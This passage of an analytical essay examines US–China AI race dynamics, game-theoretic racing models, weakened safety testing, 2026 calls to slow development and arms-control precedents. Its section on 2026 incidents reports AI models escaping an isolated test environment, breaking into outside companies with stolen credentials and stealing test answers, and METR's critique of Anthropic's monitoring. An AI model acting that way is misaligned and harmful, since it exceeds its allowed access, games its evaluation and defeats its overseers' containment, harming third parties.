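3. If it doesn't, the leader wins, and the second team's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. Overtaking therefore pays if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can maintain safety of at most D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more, without tempting the second team to cut corners and overtake. With a lead (D) of 0.3 and an e of 1, the leader can maintain safety of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.4, the leader can maintain safety of 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. The technology and the lead are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from e, which measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

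A government wrongly convinced that China will race whatever happens will probably also expect the worst from a Chinese victory, which raises its enmity (e). Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same e, but their derivation shows that the leader's safety is limited by the second team's e, which the leader has to guess. If the second team's e is really 0.4 and the leader believes it is 1, the leader will cut its safety from 0.75 to 0.3 to prevent an attempt to overtake that would never have come. That mistake alone adds 45 percentage points to the chance of disaster.

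An agreement could do better still. If both teams promised complete safety, the leader would win and get 1 rather than 0.75, and a second team with an e of 0.4 would get 0.6 rather than 0.45, so the second team would accept. However, it could then cheat by lowering its safety to just under 0.7, which would win it the race and a payoff of nearly 0.7. The second team is therefore a willing rival only if the leader can detect cheating and respond in time.

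The model assumes that a team taking no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and nobody knows where a real laboratory would fall on its scale, so these percentages should not be read as forecasts.

### What the teams know about each other

The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

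| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 52% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 35% |

The risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that might be far ahead or far behind expects to gain little by skimping on safety. Once teams know, a weak team sees that it has to take risks to win, or a leader sees that its rival is close and has reason to take risks too. If teams already know their own capabilities, as large laboratories roughly do, sharing that information with each other can reduce the risk when enmity is low. In the right-hand column, sharing lowers the risk from 52% to 35%, because a leader that knows it is well ahead can be more careful.

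The table describes teams that are already racing and cannot make agreements, so it does not show that inspections are dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach. They also treat enmity as fixed and known, so their model leaves out the benefit of discovering that a rival is less hostile than it seemed.

Later models have changed several of these assumptions. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a catastrophe can be much worse than losing, and luck partly determines who wins. The racing state's level of safety is also fixed, so the risk does not spiral upward as each side responds to the other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams can keep undercutting each other's precautions until none are left. Which model is more accurate depends on whether developers keep some minimum of safety for their own sake, which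 is partly an empirical question.

### How testing has changed

OpenAI said that it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. Some had less than a week to test o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that it took two months of testing to discover some of its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may be true, so the shorter schedule does not prove that the tests became worse, but automation does not help find dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

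Developers have loosened their commitments too. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions included announcing the change and first judging that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (Perrigo, 2026) that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

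Most of this pressure came from other companies. Criddle's sources said OpenAI needed to keep its edge over competitors such as Google, Meta and xAI, and neither revised policy depends on what the Chinese government does. The clearest example of Chinese pressure on a release schedule also came from a company, DeepSeek. When it released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

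Pressure attributed to the Chinese state is much easier to find in arguments about regulation. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) finds no meaningful regulation of either the race between companies or the race between superpowers. Washington's fear of China might have less effect on how long testers get than on whether the law guarantees them any time.

Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that an agreement with China would reduce the risk of disaster far more if it also bound the American companies. With enmity (e) at 1 and capabilities known to everyone, six teams have an 86% chance of disaster, and five teams still have an 83% chance. Removing a single Chinese competitor would therefore do little if five American companies went on racing each other just as fiercely. If an agreement with China had instead made it politically possible to bind all six, almost all of that risk would be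 attributable to the failure to make the agreement.

### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its new GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger research prototype had escaped from an isolated test environment. According to Nolan, the models found an unknown security hole that gave them internet access. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names a second victim, Modal Labs.

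Anthropic soon reported incidents of its own. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company found Mythos 5 had kept treating its surroundings as simulated after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in those four cases.

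The incidents show that leading developers can fail to contain their own systems, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of racing. Both companies pointed to training models by trial and error with rewards, which can teach a model to get a high score in ways its developers never intended. Haste may have made those methods worse, but neither company mentioned haste or China in its explanation. Longer testing before release would not have been enough, because the OpenAI prototype was for internal research only. To prevent such incidents, a company has to secure a model before its own researchers use it.

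OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI added monitoring that should alert its safety staff within 30 minutes and halt the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system to block attempts to escape a test and cut most of its computing clusters' outbound internet traffic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a group that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

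In October METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had judged that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting contrary to its intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

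The review supports the concern about racing better than the break-ins do. If limited capability keeps the risk low, raising capability as fast as possible removes the main protection, even if nobody shortens a safety test. The review also shows the value of letting outsiders see confidential material, since people who read only the public version would have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring.

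### The calls to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading American laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz reports 1,224 signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and reproduces an early count by company, which had 546 from Anthropic, or about 10% of its staff, compared with about 3% of staff at OpenAI and 2% at Google. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement.

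The statement attributes the pressure to both commercial and international rivalry, since "each company—and country" feels unable to slow down alone. Individual signatories differed in emphasis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI feared that "international competitive pressures" would shrink the margin for error. Amodei later put more emphasis on business, warning in September of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* highlights his warning that swarms of rogue agents could take control of the internet, perhaps within six months.

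Altman told OpenAI's staff that month that the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with other laboratories. He said this days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). On 13 September Altman publicly supported Amodei's call. He wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on the United States could excuse recklessness or letting AI's capabilities advance faster than developers' ability to align and monitor it. He added that pacing did not mean stopping and that companies needed Washington's help with international coordination, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he also accepted that giving safety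 more weight would have a drawback.

Such statements can help executives by making their products sound powerful and their companies responsible, but executives also have something to lose. Shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 13% on the Monday after Altman's post. The statements also fit what the companies had been doing since 2025, when they began to make their safety commitments depend on what their competitors did. The statements are therefore decent evidence that laboratories would like to go more slowly than competition allows, but they don't establish how much of that competition would disappear if the US trusted China.

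The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws thought the companies could do more by themselves. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they told the laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. Such a framework would test how much of the pressure to hurry is commercial. If American companies agreed among themselves and still felt forced to hurry, the remaining pressure would have to come from abroad.

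### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in favour of racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), on the grounds that a healthy lead makes safety possible. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, can spend six months making a dangerous system safe and still arrive first. On this view, the United States should race now so that it can slow down at the critical moment.

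Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports part of this argument, since the leader's safety rises with its lead, D. But their model treats D as fixed, while a real country has to race to increase it. If the rival speeds up in response, both sides may go faster without the lead growing. The rest of the argument assumes that the leader will be willing to give up its lead to slow down for safety when the time comes.

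Companies have sometimes slowed down for safety. OpenAI was well ahead of its competitors when it spent six months on safety work for GPT-4. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says that Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the best public systems had narrowed the gap. The pauses of 2026 are further examples, though they lasted weeks and the two main competitors paused at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other.

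The Manhattan Project, a state program, is a less encouraging precedent. The United States started it out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project did not slow down, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left. The United States was still at war with Japan and had other reasons to continue, so the case does not prove that the leader in a race never slows down, but a comfortable lead was not enough to slow this one.

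Even a leader willing to slow down may find its lead too short. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his proposals include evaluators who work inside the laboratories and a limit on how fast AI systems improve their own successors. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects that Amodei seems to think a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) believes that making the risk that small would take many years, and that America's lead over China is "nowhere near that long".

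Their disagreement depends on how long controlling superintelligence would take and how far ahead the United States is. With a one-year lead, the United States could do the work alone if it took eight months, but if it took five years, four years of work would remain when the lead ran out. Nobody knows how long the work would take. The lead is easier to estimate, and it has shrunk before. Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

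It's also unclear who could use the lead to slow down. A company three months ahead of its nearest American competitor can delay only three months before losing its position, even if the United States is a year ahead of China. To use the whole year, the government would have to make all the leading companies slow down together. A government that has resisted regulation for the sake of the race would have to reverse its policy just when it seemed closest to winning.

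A lead can still be useful against a rival that really would refuse an agreement or cheat on it, since it might be the only source of extra time. Amodei, who defends both caution and American leadership, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) for compulsory outside testing of powerful models and tighter controls on chip exports to China. But a willing rival would also slow down under an agreement, so the leader could take extra time without using up its lead. If the United States races such a rival, it takes on the risks of racing to get time that an agreement could have provided.

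### Whether safety slows anyone down

Another reply is that safety work costs so little that even a racing country can afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which gives it a lead of about one to two years. Testing a model for the ability to hack infrastructure or help build biological weapons might cost $25 million, while training a next-generation model might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI laboratories told the author that staff, complexity and delay would raise the cost of the proposed safety laws to about 1% of the cost of training. Outside audits and a way of tracking chips might add another 1%.

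A 2% cost would reduce the American advantage from ten times China's computing power to about 9.8 times. If a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of one to two years, and each doubling adds the same amount of time, America would lose three to six days. Selling China advanced chips would shrink the lead far more, since the essay cites an estimate that it could reduce the advantage to about twofold. The essay also considers ten safety measures that each add 10% to the cost of training. Training would then cost twice as much, and America would lose roughly four to seven months of its lead, which could decide a close race.

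The reply is convincing for the laws it discusses, which mostly require companies to write down safety policies, run certain tests and report the results. A government that gives up such rules for fear of China overestimates their burden, whether or not China would accept restraint. If China would accept it, the government is also misjudging its rival. The safety lost by giving up these rules should therefore not be blamed entirely on misjudging China, since correcting the estimate of their burden would be enough to restore it.

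The calculation does not cover the measures that Amodei, Altman and Lifland have been arguing about since September. A pause in training stops progress on the next model. Restrictions on how a laboratory uses its own unreleased systems, which the Hugging Face break-in suggests are necessary, would slow research that relies more and more on those systems. Both measures deliberately cause delay, to give people time to understand one system before they build the next. A country that expects its rival to keep going has a strong reason to refuse them, because it would lose the full length of the delay. If that expectation is wrong and the rival would have accepted restraint, the mistake is therefore likely to do most of its damage by preventing these slower precautions.

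## Agreements not reached, and whether the chance can return

Long pauses in training, and limits on how laboratories use their own systems, usually require an agreement with the rival. A government that seeks no agreement because it has misjudged the rival may notice its mistake later and seek one then. If the rival is still willing and the terms are still workable, the government has lost only the time in between. Otherwise, it has lost everything the agreement would have achieved.

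### What a forgone agreement is worth

A forgone agreement is one that both sides would have preferred to the race and could have verified. This excludes many failed negotiations, such as those over a treaty that Beijing would have signed but Washington could not have monitored, or one that only scientists wanted.

Suppose an agreement would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point in each of the next ten years, or roughly ten points in total. A two-year delay adds two points of risk if the opportunity to agree is sure to return. If there is a 40% probability that it never returns, the expected increase is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10, or 5.2 points. With these invented numbers, most of that increase comes from the possibility of losing the opportunity for good.

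The table lists five possible agreements, roughly in order of value. Nobody has measured these values, so the ranking is a matter of judgement.

| Agreement | What it would do | Value | Difficulty of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Let each government warn the other about an AI accident or an attack it did not order | Low to moderate | Very low |
| Shared red lines | Rule out certain uses or abilities, such as AI attacks on power grids | Moderate | High for secret uses, lower for abilities that testers can look for |
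| Caps on computing power | Limit the size of training runs or data centres | High | Moderate |
| Limits on automated AI research | Restrict the use of AI to build its own successors | High | Very high |
| Moratorium | Stop the development of more capable models | Highest, while it lasts | Moderate at first, then rising |

An incident channel is easy to agree on because neither side gives anything up. Its main use is to stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The OpenAI models that escaped in July broke into an American company, but if they had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have suspected the US government. The channel would not have helped immediately, because Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing until OpenAI traced the break-in to its own test. A channel also works only if the other side answers, and the Center for American Progress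 acknowledges that the two countries' existing hotlines have a mixed record. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Red lines are harder because the two sides first have to agree on what they are afraid of. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to define a "genuine security threat" that would require both countries to slow down. It took the phrase from a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which asked for a distinction between such threats and technological competition. The center's report also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This proposal is closer to a limit than anything in the official speeches, but it commits China to very little because it describes regulation only as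 "possible."

Caps on computing power offer a better combination of value and ease of checking. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is difficult to count. Chips are much easier to count, because a few factories make the advanced ones and training a leading model takes many thousands of them in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Automated AI research leaves no such trace, because an agent designing the next model runs on the same chips as one fixing a billing system. Inspectors would have to read the laboratory's code and logs to tell them apart.

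A moratorium could rely on the same checks as a cap on computing power, at least while only large data centres can produce dangerous models. But a party has the most to gain from cheating under a moratorium, because everyone else has stopped developing such models.

### What closes the window

A window is a period when an agreement is both acceptable to the parties and verifiable. It closes when either condition fails.

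Better algorithms are the hardest of these changes to reverse. They reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, and Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run they will let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Suppose that the requirement halves every year. An ability that takes 100,000 chips today would then take about 100 chips in ten years, and a cap that had depended on finding huge data centres would depend on finding a single room. Governments can slow further research on algorithms, but they can't make researchers forget what they have already learned. (Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall those either.)

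The more chips a country stockpiles before an agreement, the more it could also hide. If it owns one million chips and inspectors can account for 95% of them, 50,000 may be hidden. If it owns ten million and the inspectors are just as good, the number is 500,000, which might be enough for a secret project at the frontier. This problem is partly reversible, because chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, and factory records help inspectors work out how many a country should have. A few years of monitored production would shrink it, unless algorithms improved faster than the hidden chips aged.

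Hidden sites let a state use the chips it has stockpiled. A large data centre can be identified by its power lines and cooling equipment, but a state that expects limits can spread its chips over smaller buildings or put them underground. Inspectors may later find such a site through electricity records or a defector, so it isn't always lost to them permanently. But recording all the sites is much easier before anyone has a reason to hide them.

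States find an agreement harder to accept when there are more developers, because they need the consent of every state that could break it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries. Few of them could have afforded to compete at the frontier, and rising costs may keep the number low for some time. A country that drops out of the race keeps its trained researchers, so it can return faster than it first entered.

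Investment in data centres also makes a later agreement harder, because the owners would lose future income under a limit. The money already spent is not an obstacle, since it is gone whatever the government decides. Negotiators can reduce the loss by letting owners run existing models for customers while restricting the training of new ones. The loss also shrinks as the chips age, if nobody replaces them.

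The last obstacle is people who profit from the race. Rendall and colleagues compare the American technology industry's lobbying about China with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign dangers. Chinese chip-makers have a similar interest, since American export controls give them a protected market. These interests can change quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic profit from the race as much as anyone, yet they called for a slowdown in 2026, though only one that their competitors would have to join.

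### Missiles with several warheads

The United States closed off a chance of this kind around 1970. Its engineers had learned to put several nuclear warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, a system known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). The main justification was defensive. The Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and American planners feared it would extend them to the whole country. Extra warheads would overwhelm the interceptors and preserve the American ability to retaliate.

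The US first flew both of its new multiple-warhead missiles on 16 August 1968. Before that day, a ban on testing would have been relatively easy to verify, because each side could watch the other's missile flights and no general would trust a system that had never flown. Afterwards, verification was much harder, because a satellite could photograph a silo but could not show whether the missile inside carried one warhead or three.

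President Johnson had hoped to open arms talks in the autumn of 1968, but the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia four days after the first US tests of multiple-warhead missiles, and the invasion stopped him. Richard Nixon's administration continued testing through 1969 despite calls in Congress for a moratorium. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging Nixon to propose that both countries suspend deployment of strategic weapons. The first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, entered service that June.

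The two governments discussed a ban in the spring of 1970, but each proposed terms it could expect the other to reject. The Americans offered to ban testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet territory. Only the United States had tested the system, so a test ban would have kept the Soviet Union behind, and the Soviet government had always refused inspectors. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up under a ban that nobody could verify. The arms agreements of 1972 removed the main reason for the extra warheads by tightly limiting missile defences, but they did not limit the warheads themselves.

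The Soviet Union tested its own system in 1973 and soon began deploying it on larger missiles. By the early 1980s its 308 heaviest missiles could carry about 3,000 warheads, or three for each of the thousand American Minuteman silos. When every missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses at least one of its own missiles for each one it destroys. A missile with ten warheads can threaten five silos with two warheads each, so both sides have more to gain from striking first. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with these weapons more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

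Whether this was a forgone agreement depends on the year. By 1970, Moscow probably would not have accepted any ban that Washington could check. A test ban before August 1968 would have treated the two countries alike, and both could have monitored it. But Washington never offered one, and Soviet planners already wanted better missiles, so it is uncertain whether Moscow would have accepted.

Undoing the decision to put multiple warheads on missiles was slow and incomplete. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed a treaty limiting their land-based missiles to one warhead each, but it never came into force. The United States met that limit by 2014, while Russia kept building new missiles designed to carry several warheads.

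### How the bomb stayed

Nuclear weapons as a whole are a more extreme case. Walker (2020) lists lock-in, entrenchment and path dependence among the terms social scientists use for strong, lasting resistance to change. In this usage, a technology is locked in when giving it up has become so difficult that its adoption is almost irreversible.

The political scientist Matthew Rendall asks how this happened to the bomb in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). According to Rendall's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, one reason is that people disagreed early on about whether the bomb endangered humanity or required extraordinary measures, so governments did not treat its control as urgent while control was still fairly simple. When the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international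 authority in 1946, it had fewer than a dozen bombs and no other country had any. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested a bomb in 1949.

After that, nuclear weapons became hard to give up because many people came to believe that they prevented wars. Rendall accepts that this belief keeps the weapons in place but thinks that relying on them in the long term is likely to lead to catastrophe. In their paper on AI, Rendall and colleagues add that decades without nuclear war have led governments to act as if deterrence would work forever.

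The argument explains well why disarmament is so difficult now. It's weaker as proof that the world missed a chance at an agreement in 1946, because Stalin wanted his own bomb and the American plan would have let the United States keep its stockpile until the controls were working.

Rendall tentatively thinks that the same features may apply to AI. The disagreement about the danger certainly does. The second feature is much stronger for AI, since a bomb is useful only as a threat, while hospitals, companies and armies use AI every day. That would make a total ban nearly impossible. A limit on systems more capable than today's would be easier to accept because nobody depends on them yet, but it would become harder to accept with each new generation of models that people got used to.

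### What opens it again

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. During the crisis the Americans took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

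Alarm helped produce the test ban, but the three governments had been negotiating one since 1958, and public anger about radioactive fallout had grown for years. The talks had stalled over inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. In the summer of 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban. Each country could detect the remaining kinds from outside the other's borders, so the negotiators no longer had to agree on inspections, and they finished the text in less than two weeks.

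This made the treaty possible but also limited its value. The superpowers moved their tests underground and ran more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. The crisis also persuaded Soviet leaders never again to negotiate from such a weak position, and they greatly expanded their missile force. A frightening incident can make governments keener on both talks and weapons. The fear also fades, so negotiators have to use it quickly, and having a draft ready helps.

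Rough parity can also create a chance for agreement. A state far behind its rival dislikes a freeze, and one far ahead may see no need for it. The Soviet Union agreed to limit its long-range missiles only when it had about as many as the United States. One technical breakthrough can end parity, so an agreement that depends on parity needs to be in place before that happens.

New leaders can reverse a policy within months, but their successors can reverse it again just as quickly, which affects what a rival will offer. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an essay in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, says that many Chinese observers doubt that American promises will last. They fear that if China accepted real constraints, Congress or a later administration would use the same arrangements to accuse it of cheating.

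Better verification lasts longest, because a method of inspection doesn't disappear when a government changes. Satellites made the missile agreements of the 1970s possible by letting each side count silos without entering the other's territory. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could itself help monitor agreements. But better hiding can cancel out better inspection, and smaller data centres may spread faster than the tools for finding them.

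### Why talks with China resumed

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, explains that the United States sent technical experts to the May 2024 talks in Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted an end to export controls. Later that year the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. The second Trump administration at first showed little interest in restarting the safety talks and negotiated with China mainly about chips.

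In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of users access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding unknown security holes in software and could reportedly turn them into working attacks very quickly. On 24 April a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in May.

Chinese officials also changed their view of Mythos, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. They first suspected American hype, or a pretext for denying China access. Then they began to worry that American companies would own powerful hacking tools while Chinese telecommunications and logistics networks remained exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. She adds that Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance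 to leap ahead, so it will probably promote and regulate them at the same time.

The alarm came when American and Chinese AI were roughly at parity, so it is hard to say whether the alarm or the parity mattered more. In May, Anthropic's chief executive put China's best systems six to twelve months behind Mythos. The US government's testing centre estimated that one leading Chinese model lagged by eight months, and the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at seven. Geopolitechs explains why a short lag would interest Washington in talks. If American models had to pass a review before release, Chinese models would catch up faster unless they faced one too. Restricting access to a dangerous American model would also achieve little if criminals could get an equivalent from China a few months later.

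The July break-ins added to the pressure. On 16 September, eight days after ruling out a pause, Bessent told Curi and Caputo that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. Within ten days, the two governments had agreed on the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their announcements, which are almost identical except that the American side preferred the term "super intelligence".

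The speed of this suggests that the two governments could have agreed to the incident channel earlier. It took about four months from the summit in May, neither government made a concession for it, and it doesn't depend on any technology that was missing in 2024. The two-year delay seems to have done little harm, as no AI accident is known to have caused a crisis between the countries in that time. Washington also missed out on some information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said that safety talks offer valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

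There is much less evidence about larger agreements. Singer thinks the Americans were right not to trade chips for safety commitments in 2024 and should refuse again. If Singer is right, the two countries missed no agreement of this kind. But they are not known to have discussed specific terms, so they may have missed one without knowing it.

### What can still be agreed

Cooperation is easier in some ways than it was in 2024. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder found similar to his company's. Experts on both sides could compare methods for provoking dangerous behaviour in a model. Singer would withhold the exact prompts that extract sensitive information, as well as specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. The Center for American Progress adds that Washington now has what amounts to a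 secret licensing system for advanced models, so it could no longer object that it never interferes with releases.

The same organisation's list of goals for September gives a rough measure of progress. The governments set up the emergency channel it wanted and promised another meeting. They did not publish a definition of a genuine security threat or a joint commitment to share research on controlling AI, and the presidents issued no joint statement about losing control. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent described the dialogue's purpose as guarding against shared risks and preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Common testing methods, more detailed rules for the incident channel and a short list of forbidden uses all fit that purpose.

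Deeper limits have become harder to agree on. In 2024 a restriction on automated AI research would have applied mostly to future plans, while in 2026 it would take away tools that laboratories use every day. Both countries also have more chips for inspectors to find. Inspections would be more intrusive than those in nuclear treaties, because checking a model thoroughly requires access to its weights, code and training data. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese experts would probably see such access as a red line, since an inspector could copy the material. Promises made without that access may be impossible to enforce. A cap on computing power partly avoids the problem, because inspectors can count chips without seeing what runs on them.

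Current proposals differ widely in how long they assume an agreement will remain possible. MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, less than the largest models of 2023 needed. It would also require any group of more than sixteen H100 chips (Nvidia's leading product in 2023), or their equivalent, to be in monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips, running at 40% of their theoretical speed, would take about five years to reach the training limit. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, then after five years the same chips could do equivalent work in two months. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms. It assumes that governments will act early, while dangerous training still needs more hardware than a small group can hide.

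Rendall and colleagues cite *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, among the calls for international restrictions or a moratorium. The year in its title is fourteen years after its publication, which fits the view of the group's Eli Lifland that making superintelligence safe would take many years. A slowdown that long would have to last through at least three American presidential elections, so it depends heavily on the durable commitments that Chinese observers doubt the United States can make.

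William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, has proposed a global convention to govern the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Waiting for clear signs of an explosion would make the danger easier to believe, as the Cuban missile crisis did with nuclear war, but it would leave diplomats very little time. The test-ban negotiators finished in two weeks because they had already spent five years on the problem. A late convention would likewise need much of its text and inspection system prepared beforehand.

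### Negotiating from strength

Supporters of racing reply that a strong country gets better agreements. In May 2026 Bessent said that the United States could hold talks with China about AI because it was ahead. On this view, racing creates the chance for an agreement, and a country that slowed down first would have nothing to bargain with. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead gives a country room to work on safety, and he also expects it to let Washington oversee an international safety regime.

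The best historical example of a rejected agreement that was reached later is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles aimed at western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy 572 American missiles in response and offered to negotiate at the same time. In 1981 the United States proposed that both sides give up such missiles entirely, but Moscow refused. The Soviet delegation walked out when the American missiles arrived in 1983, but it came back in 1985. Two years later Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the treaty, which was very close to the American proposal and included inspections on each other's territory. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

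Moscow probably would not have accepted those terms if NATO had deployed nothing. But the deployment was not the only cause. By the time Moscow accepted, Gorbachev had come to power and wanted to reduce military spending. The United States was also catching up in this class of missile rather than extending a lead. Most importantly, it was willing to destroy the missiles it had built. The warheads it deployed in 1970 had also given it strength, and some officials defended them as a bargaining chip, but once the military had them, it did not want to trade them away.

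Strength therefore helps if the stronger side is willing to give something up and the rival believes this. Trump's position in 2026 makes that difficult. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, AsiaOne reported, Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that regards its lead as its main protection can't easily offer to reduce it. Rendall and colleagues raise a similar objection to Aschenbrenner's assumption that a victorious Washington would care about a safety regime, as they see little sign of such concern in the present administration.

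AI also differs from missiles in what remains after a deal. Soviet and American crews could cut a missile in half and return to the situation of a few years before. If the United States gains strength by discovering better algorithms, it can't destroy them afterwards, and they will make any later limit harder to verify. A bargaining position based on spare chips or data centres would be less harmful, because a government can sell them, switch them off or open them to inspectors.

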